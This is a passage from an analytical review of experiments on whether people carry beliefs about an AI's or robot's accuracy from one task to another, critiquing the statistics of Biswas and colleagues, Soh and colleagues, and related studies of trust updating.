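Every group saw a success, and none saw a failure. Nobody gave the ratings twice without a demonstration in between, so some of the change could have come from being asked again. The researchers also didn't check whether participants had noticed that the devices were different. Such checks matter. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), which studied moral judgements of AI, excluded about 18 per cent of recruits from each of its two studies because they couldn't identify the type of agent involved.

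People can also carry beliefs over to a different agent, so their response to it is not a baseline of zero carryover. *The AI Double Standard* found that one AI's bad behaviour can worsen people's views of other AIs. If the same is true of accuracy, a person may expect less of the new agent because of the old one's errors. Subtracting the person's response to the new agent would then remove some of the carryover and leave only the part specific to the original system.

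### Scales, repeated questions and feedback

Some people seldom give a rating above 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, while others give anything acceptable an 80. Like optimism, these habits produce a positive slope even when beliefs don't carry over from one task to the next. Comparing before-and-after ratings removes a constant tendency to answer high or low, but people who use only part of the scale will still report small changes even when their beliefs have changed a lot.

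Repeated questioning is harder to deal with. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants gave six ratings at the start of each task and four more after every item, so they had given 46 ratings before they reported a prior for their second task. The question about that prior was almost identical to one they had just answered ten times about the old task. A participant who had last set the slider to 45 might leave it near 45 just to be consistent.

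Randomising the AI's accuracy doesn't solve this. If the AI performs poorly, people lower their ratings during the first task, and those who want to be consistent start lower on the second. The AI's performance does cause the lower starting ratings, but it may do so only because the researcher kept asking for ratings. To find out, a researcher could have half the participants do the first task without giving any ratings, then compare the two halves' starting ratings on the second task.

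In experiments by Biswas and colleagues and by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants were told after every item whether the AI had been right. Biswas and colleagues argue that without the correct answer, nobody could tell whether people had misjudged the AI or the task. They add that some real users get similar feedback, for example when they run code that an AI has written. But a user who asks an AI to plan a trip to Lisbon may not discover until she arrives that the museum is closed on Mondays, and she may never notice a grammar mistake. People can't carry over failures they don't notice, so these experiments may exaggerate carryover from failures. On the other hand, users without feedback may rely more on a general impression of the AI, which would increase carryover.

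### A design that would separate the two beliefs

The best design would start half the participants with grammar and half with trip planning. Within each half, participants would be randomly assigned an AI that was right either 30 or 90 per cent of the time. Everyone would then give one estimate of how accurate they expected either the same AI or a clearly different one to be, on either the same task or the other one.

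The invented results below are for people who started with grammar. Each figure is the difference in expected accuracy between those who saw the first AI get 90 per cent right and those who saw it get 30 per cent right.

| AI that the participant rates | Grammar | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI | 30 points | 10 points |
| A different AI | 12 points | 4 points |

The 4 points for a different AI on a different task reflect changed views of AI in general, as well as mood and habits with the slider. The same AI gets 10 points on trip planning, and the 6 points above that baseline of 4 reflect a belief about that system. A different AI gets 12 points on grammar, and the 8 points above the baseline reflect a belief about how well AIs handle grammar. Subtracting the 4, 6 and 8 points from the 30 for the same AI on grammar leaves 12, which reflect a belief about how well this particular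 AI handles grammar. Repeating the calculation for people who started with trip planning would show whether the results depend on which task came first.

To interpret the 4 points, the researcher could also use the same slider to ask about something unrelated to AI, such as the chance that a train will arrive on time. If answers to that question also differ between good and poor AI performance, mood or slider habits are affecting the responses.

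Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people, 400 in each of four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6 points that belong to the system. This estimate uses the standard deviations from the optimism example and covers only the trip-planning column. Asking participants for a prior before the first task would reduce the noise, but it would also bring back the pressure to be consistent. A sensible compromise would be to ask a random half of them.

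## An experiment with one AI and three tasks

The most direct test so far of whether people reset their beliefs about an AI is an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which the same people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about photographs. The researchers conclude that people do not reset, mainly because someone whose belief about the AI is 10 points higher after one task starts the next with a belief about 3 points higher. The experiment does contain good evidence of carryover, but the best of it is in the paper's appendix. People who had just watched the AI get 90 per cent of a task right expected it to score about 5 points higher on the next task than did people who had watched it get 30 per cent right.

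### What participants did and saw

The 240 participants were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They received £2.25 and could earn up to £3 more for good performance, so they had some reason to care whether the AI was right. Biswas and colleagues began with 293 submissions, then removed 18 people who failed comprehension checks and 35 who broke the rules, for example by trying to access the solutions stored behind the website.

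Each person did ten items of each task, for a total of 7,200 items. In the grammar task, they judged whether a sentence was correct. In the travel task, they planned a one-day itinerary from structured information, and the researchers made sure each item had only one right answer. The photograph questions covered ten categories of everyday knowledge.

Every task started with a tutorial. Participants then gave their prior and rated their self-confidence and trust. They also said what they would believe about the AI if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. On each item, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one, so even people who never delegated to the AI saw its whole record.

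The AI got three of the ten grammar items right, six of the travel items and nine of the photograph questions, with its mistakes in random positions. Biswas and colleagues chose these levels so that people could easily tell them apart, not to match any real model's accuracy. They put the tasks in the order of difficulty that benchmark results suggested. On grammar, the AI did worse than random guessing, which would be right about half the time because each sentence is either correct or incorrect. Few people will ever use a grammar checker that bad. Such a strange failure might make a strong impression, or people might see it as peculiar to the grammar task and irrelevant to travel.

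Two details of the procedure may have encouraged people to think about the AI as a whole. When participants reported their prior, they said how likely the AI was to be right "in the next trial", and the question didn't name the task. At the end of each task, they also filled in a short questionnaire about their overall trust in the system, which ordinary users don't do between chats.

### The estimates

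The carryover analysis covers only the second and third tasks, because no task comes before the first. That leaves 480 priors, two from each person. Biswas and colleagues' preregistered main analysis predicts each prior from the same person's posterior for the previous task, adjusting for which of the three tasks it was and whether it came second or third. The table shows the results of this analysis and of the other versions they tried.

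| Predictor of the next prior | Type of analysis | Estimate (standard error) | Difference in the next prior for a 10-point difference in the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous posterior | Random intercepts (the main analysis) | 0.296 (0.043) | 3.0 points |
| Previous posterior | Random intercepts, allowing for AI literacy and need for cognition | 0.297 (0.040) | 3.0 points |
| Previous posterior | All observations pooled | 0.432 (0.045) | 4.3 points |
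| Previous posterior | Person fixed effects | 0.041 (0.050) | 0.4 points |
| AI's accuracy on the previous task | Random intercepts, posterior left out | 0.088 (0.023) | 0.9 points |
| AI's accuracy on the previous task | Pooled, posterior included | 0.018 (0.024) | 0.2 points |

The main estimate of the slope is 0.296, with a margin of error from roughly 0.21 to 0.38. If one participant finished the grammar task thinking the AI was 30 per cent accurate and another finished it thinking 70 per cent, their priors for the travel task would differ by about 12 points on average, down from 40. The slope would be 1 if people simply kept their old numbers, so even on this estimate they are much closer to resetting than to carrying everything over.

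The pooled analysis treats the 480 priors as one collection, without giving each person a baseline. Its slope of 0.432 is the source of the "3–4 points" in the paper's summary. Biswas and colleagues present it as a robustness check on the main result, but it also gives reason for caution, because the estimate drops by almost a third once the analysis partly accounts for two priors coming from the same person.

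With person fixed effects, the slope falls almost to zero (0.041, with a margin of error from about −0.06 to 0.14) and is not statistically different from zero. Biswas and colleagues report this in a separate appendix table but don't discuss it in their results, where they write that posteriors strongly predicted priors "across specifications". They should have mentioned the exception there. It doesn't prove that people reset their beliefs, though, because this method greatly underestimates carryover when each person supplies only two priors.

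So the pooled slope is probably too high and the fixed-effects slope too low. The main estimate lies between them, but that is no reason to believe it, because random intercepts remove only part of the effect of stable optimism. The slope stayed at 0.297 when the researchers controlled for AI literacy and need for cognition, but this adds little support because neither measures how high a person tends to set the slider.

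### People whose answers hardly moved

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second paper on the same data, suggests how large these stable differences may be. The researchers fitted a range of models to each person's ten reports on each task, including a flat line, which means that the person's estimate did not change whatever the AI did. For 42 of the 240 participants, a flat line was the best description in all three tasks. A person whose reports were flat in both other tasks had an 82 per cent chance of flat reports in the current one, compared with 11 per cent for a person whose reports were flat in neither. These classifications are rough because each rests on only ten reports. When the researchers simulated people whose beliefs never moved, their method recognised only 60 per cent of them.

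Flat reports can make the slope suggest carryover where there is none. Suppose a participant answers 70 to every question about the AI. Her posterior for grammar and her prior for travel are both 70, so in a regression she looks like a perfect case of carryover. But nothing the AI did affected her prior for travel, so by the definition used here she has reset.

By a rough calculation, this could account for two-fifths of the pooled estimate. If each of the 42 stuck to one number throughout, and their numbers had the same average and spread as everyone else's, they would produce a pooled slope of 42/240, or about 0.18, even if the other 198 people carried over nothing. Assuming that all 42 kept one number throughout is extreme, because someone can give flat reports within each task and still pick a new number for the next one. Biswas and colleagues do not report how many people did so. Flat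 reports also don't prove that a person's beliefs stayed the same, since she may have changed her mind a little and not bothered to move the slider, or she may think in round numbers.

### What the AI's accuracy did to the next prior

The estimate of 0.088 doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the order of the tasks, which the researchers assigned at random. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the previous task raised the next prior by 0.088 points. Between the worst task and the best there are 60 points of accuracy, so:

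0.088 × 60 = 5.3 points

The margin of error runs from about 2.6 to 8 points. If people had fully reset their beliefs, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance.

Five points is small for such a large difference in what people saw, but a rational user might carry over that much. In the simple model described earlier, a user's new prior moves by 0.05 points per point of surprise if her uncertainty about the AI's overall ability has a standard deviation of 5 points, and by 0.18 if the standard deviation is 10. The estimate of 0.088 falls between the two.

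The effect of a first task on a second may well be larger than 5 points, because the estimate also averages in the third task, which is less informative. If people weigh their two earlier experiences equally, the third task would show no effect, and the effect on the second task alone would be about 10 points. If people remember only the latest task, the effect would be about 5 points on both tasks. Biswas and colleagues do not give separate estimates for the second and third tasks, which would be easy to add and useful.

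### Why the effect of accuracy seems to vanish

When Biswas and colleagues put both the previous accuracy and the previous posterior into one model, the estimate for accuracy fell to 0.018, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that subjective impressions shape priors and that true accuracy does not. They describe this figure as the result of using accuracy instead of the posterior, but the model in their table includes both. When accuracy replaces the posterior, the estimate is 0.088.

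The drop from 0.088 to 0.018 is expected if accuracy affects the next prior by changing the posterior. A participant watches the AI fail at grammar, thinks less of it, and carries some of that lower opinion into the travel task. Comparing only people with the same posterior excludes this route. The analysis can then detect only an influence of accuracy that doesn't depend on what people think of the AI at the end of the old task, and there's little reason to expect one. Similarly, among drivers with equal blood alcohol, the number of drinks they had would make hardly any difference to their reactions.

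Holding the posterior constant also biases the comparison. Suppose two participants both end a task with an estimate of 50, but one has seen the AI get three out of ten right and the other has seen it get nine right. The first is probably an optimist, since she is still at 50 after seven mistakes, and the second is probably a sceptic. The optimist will tend to expect more of the AI on the next task, although she has just seen it do much worse. This lowers the estimated effect of accuracy, so 0.018 may be too low even for the influence that doesn't pass through the posterior.

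Biswas and colleagues recognise this point when they mention the 0.088 result and say that participants seem to use the AI's performance only insofar as it changes their posterior. That describes the evidence fairly, but it doesn't fit well with their broader claim that expectations follow impressions *rather than* performance, because the impressions came partly from the performance.

### The missing figure

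The slope of 0.296 partly reflects people's stable optimism. The 5-point effect excludes that optimism, but it relates the next prior to the AI's accuracy rather than to people's earlier beliefs. Dividing the 5-point effect by the effect of accuracy on the old posterior would give the share of a change in belief that carries over to the next task.

Biswas and colleagues do not report the effect on the posterior, and it can't be worked out from their published tables, which imply different answers. The fall from 0.088 to 0.018 implies that posteriors were only about 10 points higher after the photographs than after grammar, which would mean that people carry over about half of a change in belief. The regressions on priors and on changes in belief, taken together, imply a difference of more than 30 points, which would mean that people carry over about a sixth. Neither calculation is exact,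 since the tables come from different types of regression. Biswas and colleagues link to a file of the data in their second paper, and a simple regression on it would give the effect.

### A drop during the task and a rise afterwards

One further analysis concerns the gap between each new prior and the posterior just before it. According to Biswas and colleagues, priors were on average slightly lower than the preceding posteriors, by 2.56 points, though not significantly so. But 2.56 is the regression's intercept, which describes only people who did grammar as their second task. The regression adds 7.36 points for travel, 9.03 for photographs and 3.36 for a task in third place. Since each task came second and third equally often, the average over everyone is:

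−2.56 + (7.36 + 9.03)/3 + 3.36/2 = 4.6 points

New priors were therefore about 4.6 points higher than the posteriors before them. This fits with a figure in the second paper, in which Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI fell by an average of 4.9 points between the start and the end of a task. So the typical participant's estimate of the AI fell a little during a task, then returned to about its earlier starting level when the next task began.

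This looks more like resetting than inertia, but it is a weak test. With a slope of 0.3, people who had lowered their estimates by 5 points would carry only 1.5 points into the next task, and the figures aren't precise enough to tell 1.5 from zero. Carryover can also cancel out in the average, if people who had seen a good record started high and people who had seen a bad one started low.

The extra rise for travel and photographs also has a simple explanation. People about to start on the photographs had just seen the AI score 30 or 60 per cent, an average of 45. The average was 60 before travel and 75 before grammar. Those who had just seen the worst performance had the lowest posteriors, so their beliefs had the most room to rise. Among people with the same posterior, priors were 0.5 points lower for travel than for grammar and 2.5 points lower for photographs, and neither difference was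 significant, so the rise is not a sign that people expected the AI to be good with photographs.

Participants seem to have started every task with much the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, even though it would turn out to be three times as accurate on photographs as on grammar. This gives some support to the idea that people rely on a general belief about an AI when they have no experience of it on the task at hand. But participants may just not have known which of the three tasks would be hard for an AI.

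### Belief inertia or some carryover

Biswas and colleagues call their finding "systematic belief inertia". They say users build one mental model of a single AI agent, anchor on their latest impression of it and apply that impression even to tasks where it is not informative. They worry that users impressed by a model's fluent writing will trust it too much with facts, and that users who see a few mistakes will avoid features that work well.

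The effect of accuracy supports part of this. Something about the previous task changed what people expected of the AI next, so people, as a group, didn't fully reset their beliefs. The nearly equal priors for the three tasks also fit. But the word "inertia" also suggests that old beliefs persist strongly and that people are wrong to let them. The evidence for how strongly they persist is the slope of 0.296, and an unknown part of that slope comes from stable optimism and fixed habits with the slider. Whether people were wrong depends on how closely they thought the AI's abilities were linked, which the researchers didn't ask.

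It is safer to conclude only that after the AI did badly on a task, people expected somewhat less of it on the next one. The effect was probably between 3 and 8 points for the largest contrast in the experiment, and perhaps more between a first task and a second. This average could arise if everyone carried over a little, or if a few people carried over a great deal and most carried over nothing. The 42 people with flat reports make it quite likely that some people carried over their beliefs and others didn't.

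Even the weaker conclusion leaves open what "something about the previous task" was. The AI was always poor at grammar and always good at photographs, so nobody can separate the effect of its mistakes from the effect of doing grammar. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks weren't equally difficult and that this is a problem for their results on self-confidence and delegation, but it is also a problem for carryover. A participant who has just learned that she can't spot errors in her own language may feel less sure of everything, including the AI. She may also dispute the answer key, since people disagree about grammar more than about what is in a photograph, and end up annoyed with the whole exercise.

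The experiment also has no group that switched to a different AI, so the 5 points may reflect a lower opinion of AI in general, or a bad mood. Within the paper's account, this comparison matters most for the idea that people have a mental model of a single agent.

Another limit is the short time between tasks. Judging by the rates of pay, the whole session took less than an hour, so people gave each new prior a few minutes after the last mistake. A user who has a bad experience with an AI's grammar on Monday and asks it about Lisbon on Thursday may have forgotten the details, or may remember only that the AI was useless.

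### How others have used the result

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new participants. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses data from the original 240 people, so it can't confirm the finding independently.

Other researchers have started to cite the experiment, sometimes for claims it doesn't support. Pochampally and colleagues, in their study of students using an AI agent, appear to draw on it when they write that people update their expectations conservatively across tasks, and that this suggests early interactions have an outsized influence on later delegation. But the experiment found conservative updating within tasks. The carryover analysis doesn't include delegation, and it uses only the immediately preceding task, so it can't show that early experiences count for more than recent ones.

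Carryover of this size may not occur outside the laboratory, where nobody supplies the correct answer after each item. The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave people repeated advice from an AI that was right every time, half the time or never. When people received outside feedback on its accuracy, they followed the helpful AI 67 per cent of the time and the useless one 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, they did not learn to rely more on the helpful one. Reliance tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The experiments measured reliance on advice, not beliefs about a new task, but they suggest that many users would finish a bad grammar session without a lower opinion of the AI to carry over to the trip.

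## How much people learn about an AI within a single task

People can only carry over to a new task what they learned in the old one. Suppose the AI gets seven sentences out of ten wrong and the user's estimate of its accuracy stays at 70 per cent. Her prior for the Lisbon trip will then be the same as if she had never done the first task. A researcher will record a reset, although the user may see no difference between the two tasks. A small carryover can therefore mean either that people treat the tasks as separate or that they learned little from the first one.

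### The Beta-Binomial model

The usual standard for how much someone should learn from a run of right and wrong answers is the *Beta-Binomial model*. It treats a prior as a record of imagined trials. If the user's 70 per cent is worth ten imagined trials, it is as though she had already seen the AI get seven answers right and three wrong. She adds each real answer to this record, and her new belief is the share that are right. One wrong answer takes her to 7/11, or 64 per cent, and one right answer would have taken her to 8/11, or 73 per cent. Each step follows the same formula, in which a right answer counts as 100 and a wrong one as 0:

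change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (imagined trials + real trials so far)

The user in the first example moved from 70 to 50 per cent after seeing three right answers and seven wrong ones. If her prior carried as much weight as ten trials, she followed Bayes' rule exactly, because (7 + 3)/20 is 50 per cent. If it carried the weight of only three and a third trials, she should have dropped to 40 per cent, and she moved only two-thirds of that distance. We therefore can't tell whether she updated too little without knowing how firmly she held her first view.

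In this model the order of the answers makes no difference, and each new answer counts for less than the one before. Both properties depend on the assumption that the AI's accuracy stays the same throughout the task.

### Two hypothetical questions

Biswas and colleagues used people's replies to the two hypothetical questions about a right and a wrong next answer to estimate how firmly they held their priors. In the model, a prior has the weight of some number of imagined trials, and the gap between the two replies is 100 points divided by one more than that number. Someone who says 73 and 64 has a gap of 9 points, so her prior has the weight of about ten trials. A gap of 20 points implies four trials, and a gap of 50 implies one.

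The researchers then calculated how far each answer should have moved people's beliefs under Bayes' rule and compared that with how far they did move. On average, people moved in the right direction but only 0.52 times as far as they should have (margin of error about 0.40 to 0.64). Handling unusable replies in other ways gave 0.47 to 0.49. At half the Bayesian rate, a user with a prior of 70 worth ten trials would end the grammar task at 60 instead of 50, and would have half as much change in belief to carry over to the next task.

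"Half the Bayesian rate" here means only that people changed their estimates half as much as their own forecasts implied. A participant who says that one mistake would lower her estimate by 30 points, and then lowers it by 15, counts as conservative, even though 15 points is a lot for one mistake. A participant who says that hardly anything would change her mind counts as a good Bayesian if she then barely changes her estimate.

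### Whether noise explains the shortfall

Random error in the hypothetical replies could produce part of this result even if everyone updated perfectly. For the first item, the required step is proportional to the gap between the two replies, so any error in the gap is also error in the predictor, which pulls the regression slope towards zero. The quality checks make this worse by rejecting people who say that a right answer would lower their estimate. This removes many of the gaps that error has made too small and keeps those it has made too large.

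The table shows what would happen if everyone had a prior worth ten trials and followed Bayes' rule exactly, but their two hypothetical replies had independent, normally distributed errors.

| Standard deviation of the error in each reply | Share of people who fail the check | Estimated slope for the first item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5 points | 10% | 0.66 |
| 10 points | 26% | 0.41 |

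The distortion shrinks as real answers come to outweigh the imagined ones. Over all ten items, the figure in the last row would rise to about 0.55, close to what Biswas and colleagues found.

An error of 10 points is plausible. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, fitted learning models to people's ratings of an automated aid and found that individual ratings scattered around the best model by 10 to 21 points. Some of that scatter will come from flaws in the model, though, and people who answer two hypothetical questions side by side probably make similar errors on both, which would cancel out in the difference between their answers. Error in the reported prior also has the opposite effect on the first item.

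The number of rejected replies suggests that many participants found the questions hard. The strictest rule kept only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates. Looser rules gave similar results, but this is not very reassuring, because every rule keeps the people with large gaps, who have the largest Bayesian steps and so the most influence on the slope. One rule replaced unusable replies with a standard prior strength of 5, 10 or 20, but it used only 890 more updates than the rule without substitutes.

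Some of the conservatism is probably real, since Biswas and colleagues can point to decades of psychological research in which people under-react to evidence. But 0.52 is more likely too low than too high. Researchers could settle much of this with the existing data, because each participant answered the hypothetical questions three times, once per task. They could use the replies from one task to correct for error in the replies from another.

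### Where the first estimate comes from

A person's general attitude to machines has a large effect on her initial belief about an AI. Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire on dispositional trust, scored from 1 to 5. Biswas and colleagues found that each extra point was associated with a prior 8.4 points higher, or 7.3 points higher after they controlled for AI literacy and need for cognition. Someone who scored 4 would start a task about 17 points above someone who scored 2. By comparison, watching the AI get 90 per cent of the previous task right, rather than 30 per cent, raised the prior by about 5 points.

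People with higher AI literacy also gave higher priors, by 2.3 points for each point on the literacy scale. Those who enjoy thinking hard gave slightly lower priors, though this could be due to chance. The analysis uses the priors for all three tasks, so two-thirds of them came from people who had already seen the AI work on another task.

Dispositional trust seems to affect how high people's ratings are much more than how fast they learn. In the experiment with a picture-recognition aid in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, dispositional trust did not predict how much trust in the aid rose or fell after each answer, but it did predict trust after 40 trials. With equally reliable aids, two people who started 10 points apart in dispositional trust ended about 4.5 points apart in their trust in the aid. Forty answers evidently did not erase the difference, so it is unsurprising that ten answers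 per task did not remove stable optimism from the carryover data.

Personality may still affect the pattern of learning. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people by how their trust changed over time, and a model based on their personal characteristics predicted the right type 70 per cent of the time. How much better this is than always guessing the most common type depends on how common that type is.

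### The pull of recent answers

The Beta-Binomial model gives the first and latest answers equal weight, but people often don't. Strickland and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. In most groups the aid's reliability changed without warning, for example from 95 to 55 per cent.

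The researchers compared eight models of how the students learned. The Beta-Binomial model best described at most 9 per cent of the students they could classify in any group. A two-speed rule did best overall in seven of the eight groups, and a single unusual participant largely explained the exception. Under this rule, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and each moves by a fixed fraction of the surprise after every answer. She normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two are far apart, which suggests that something has changed.

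In one group, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate was 0.38, and people switched from the slow estimate to the fast one when the two differed by 35 points. Someone with these values who starts at 70 would report 68 after one mistake. After a second mistake, her slow estimate is 66 and her fast one is 27, so she reports 27. One right answer brings the estimates close together again, and she reports 67. If she changed tasks just after the two mistakes, she would leave with a much worse opinion of the aid than if she had stayed for one more ship.

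Giving extra weight to recent answers is sensible when reliability can change, as it did for most of these students. But the two-speed rule also did best in the group whose aid was 75 per cent reliable throughout. Those students could not know that its reliability would stay constant. Users of commercial chatbots are in a similar position, because companies update the models.

### How recency fits with conservatism

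The same person can update conservatively and overweight recent answers, although the two sound like opposites. For example, someone might always move by 5 per cent of the surprise, while a Bayesian starts with a prior worth ten trials. On the first item the Bayesian moves by 9 per cent, so the person under-reacts by comparison. By the tenth item both move by 5 per cent. By the fortieth the Bayesian moves by only 2 per cent, so the person over-reacts.

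The tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues had only ten items each, so this person would have looked conservative until the end. The ship experiments ran to 120 or 160 items, where a fixed rate of learning shows up as recency. Someone learning at the slow rates that Strickland and colleagues estimated, 0.01 to 0.04, would look conservative for even longer. The fast estimate fits less well with a general under-reaction, because it produces sudden large drops. But small movements after most answers and large ones after a few could still average less than Bayes' rule requires.

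Some people also don't learn at all, which the averages don't show. In the ship experiments, a flat line best described between 7 and 47 per cent of the classified students, depending on the group. *The Belief Update Gate* found such people in the three-task experiment too.

### Whether failures count for too much

People's trust in an AI changes more after a failure than after a success. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on a 100-point scale after a wrong recommendation and rose by only 1.2 to 1.9 after a right one. Bayes' rule also predicts a larger change after a failure when people expect an aid to be right most of the time, so this asymmetry need not be the bias against machines it is often taken for. If someone expects an aid to be right 75 per cent of the time, a mistake differs from her expectation by 75 percentage points and a right answer by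 25, so the mistake should change her belief three times as much. In comparisons where the cases differed only in whether the recommendation was right, the drops were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as the rises. Trust isn't the same as a belief about accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but these figures give little sign that people overweighted failures.

In the same experiment, some people got a wrong recommendation after their own first answer had been right. The aid lost 5.0 points with those who ended up with the wrong answer and 3.7 with those who kept the right one. This difference is harder to defend as rational, because the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

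### Order over longer periods

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested whether trust in an aid depends on the order of its successes and failures or only on the totals. People judged which of two colours was more common over 300 trials. For one group the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent, and for another it fell from 100 to 50. Trust declined in both groups, but it grew in a later group whose aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to recover after a very poor start.

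This looks like the opposite of a recency effect, but the participants weren't told whether their answers were right. The colours were also mixed in nearly equal parts, so they may not have noticed that the aid was improving. Even the decline is uncertain, because *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 80 people in which trust didn't change in either group.

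Feedback did not make trust follow reliability either. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told another 80 people the right answer after every trial. Trust stayed flat in both groups and was higher throughout in the group that had started with the reliable aid, which suggests a lasting first impression. However, Holland and Neyedli seem to have counted repeated ratings from the same person as independent evidence in their statistical test, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

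The type of question may explain why these results differ from those of Strickland and colleagues. Rating the statement "I can trust the automated system" calls for an overall judgement, which a person can leave unchanged for 300 trials, whereas estimating the probability that the next answer will be right draws attention to the latest few answers. Reliability also changed by 10 points at a time in the colour experiments, but by up to 60 points at once in the ship experiments. Drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* lost trust in a car's automation immediately after failures and took longer to regain it, but early failures did no more relative damage to trust than late ones.

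### Seeing the whole record at once

Recency may also depend on having to remember the AI's record. In an online experiment run from Helsinki, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (*Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, 2025) showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and asked whether they would count on the ninth outcome being a success. Some people learned that the sequences were an AI's stock-market predictions, others that they were a human's, and others that they came from dice.

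How often people counted on the AI depended heavily on its overall record and hardly at all on the order of its successes and failures. They counted on it a little over 20 per cent of the time when most of its predictions had failed, and about 80 per cent of the time when most had succeeded. Reversing a sequence so that the successes came late instead of early made people very slightly less likely to count on the AI. People reacted to order in much the same way with human forecasters, but those who thought they were seeing dice rolls expected streaks to reverse.

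Participants could see all eight outcomes on the screen, so they didn't need to remember them or revise a rating as they went. They also answered only yes or no, which can't show whether their beliefs moved as far as Bayes' rule requires. Still, the result suggests that the recency effect comes at least partly from seeing answers one at a time, as people do in a chat.

If recent answers do weigh more, the three-task experiment could be used to test for carryover, though Biswas and colleagues don't report such a test. They placed the AI's mistakes at random, so participants who saw the same task and the same total score differed by chance in whether the last few grammar items were right or wrong. If people who saw the mistakes late gave lower priors for the next task, the cause would have to be the order of the answers, not the difficulty of grammar or stable optimism.

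## How task similarity and difficulty affect the spread of trust

A user who has watched an AI get seven out of ten sentences wrong might then expect it to be much worse at proofreading a letter, but only slightly worse at planning a trip. Beliefs about an AI follow a *similarity gradient* when they carry over less to less similar tasks. The best evidence for this gradient comes from experiments with robots. The experiments support it fairly well, but are much less convincing on the related claim that success spreads more easily to easier tasks and failure to harder ones.

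### Two demonstrations and three untested tasks

Soh, Shu and colleagues first reported the before-and-after experiments with a household robot and a simulated self-driving car in *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (2018), and analysed them further in their 2019 paper. The household robot had an arm on a wheeled base and performed live in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat. Six of its tasks involved picking up and placing objects, such as a lemon or a glass cup, and the other six involved moving around the room, for example to the door or behind a person. The car had six parking tasks and six driving tasks, such as merging into a lane, which participants watched from the driver's seat through a virtual-reality headset.

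Each of the 32 participants began by sorting the twelve tasks into four groups of three, with an easy and a difficult group for each category, so the difficulty ratings are the participants' own. The robot then attempted two tasks from one group and either succeeded at both or failed at both. The failures were mild because the researchers didn't want people to lose all trust in the robot. For example, the arm missed the object, or the car stopped too far ahead of the parking space.

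In the household experiment, people's trust ratings for the observed task and for another task of the same category differed by an average of 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other category. The 0.28 average must cover only tasks that also matched in difficulty, because the differences for same-category tasks of another difficulty were too large to fit it. With an average that low, at least 23 of the 32 people must have given both tasks the same rating. The driving experiment also found a significantly smaller difference within a category than between categories.

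These are differences between levels of trust, so they don't show carryover. The change in each rating after the demonstrations is better evidence. In both experiments, trust changed significantly more for the similar task than for the task from the other category. Trust in the other category also changed by more than zero, after both successes and failures. This result is weak because Soh and colleagues ignored the direction of each change. The difference between similar and dissimilar tasks doesn't have this problem.

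The sorting exercise may have exaggerated how much the spread of trust depends on task similarity. Participants who had just put an apple and a lemon in one group, and the trip to the door in another, had a strong hint, which chatbot users don't get, about which ratings should change together. The participants were also mostly in their twenties and recruited on a university campus. The researchers' laboratory, CLeAR NUS, has suggested longer experiments that would record what people do, such as taking over from the robot.

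People's scores on a questionnaire about general trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in it on the untested task from the same category as the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it on the task from the other category. When people rate a robot "in general", they seem to think mostly about the kind of task they have just watched. A drop in someone's general trust score after a failure is therefore poor evidence that they expect the robot to do worse at everything.

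### Whether difficulty gives the spread a direction

Soh and colleagues conclude that trust gained from success spreads more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. This is intuitively plausible, since a robot that can follow a moving person can probably also go to the table, but one that can reach the table may still bump into people.

The researchers compared trust in the observed task with trust in a task of the same category but another difficulty. Among people who saw the car succeed, the average difference was 1.25 points if the untested task was easier and 2.43 if it was harder. For the household tasks, the differences were 0.5 and 2.0. Both versions of the paper print the two household figures the other way round, but the accompanying sentence, the graph and the conclusion all fit only this order. After failures the pattern seemed to reverse, with distrust spreading more to harder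 tasks, but this result was not significant at the researchers' 1 per cent level.

Each of these averages comes from only roughly eight people, because about half of the participants saw successes and only about half of those saw them on difficult tasks. The driving result also looks weaker than reported. The printed averages and standard errors imply a test statistic of about 2.4, while the paper gives 3.7. With so few people, 2.4 would be significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

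A more serious problem is that the same pattern would appear even if trust did not spread between tasks. Suppose a person initially rates her trust in the AI at 6 for an easy task and 4 for a difficult one, then changes only her rating for the task she observes, as in the invented figures below.

| What she sees | Trust in the easy task afterwards | Trust in the difficult task afterwards | Difference |
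|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the difficult task | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Success at the easy task | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Failure at the difficult task | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Failure at the easy task | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The difference is smaller after a success if the untested task is the easier one, and after a failure if it is the harder one. This person has fully reset, yet both results match what Soh and colleagues report. To find out whether carryover depends on which task is harder, the researchers would need to compare how much people *changed* their ratings of easier and harder tasks. They collected and published the ratings needed for this.

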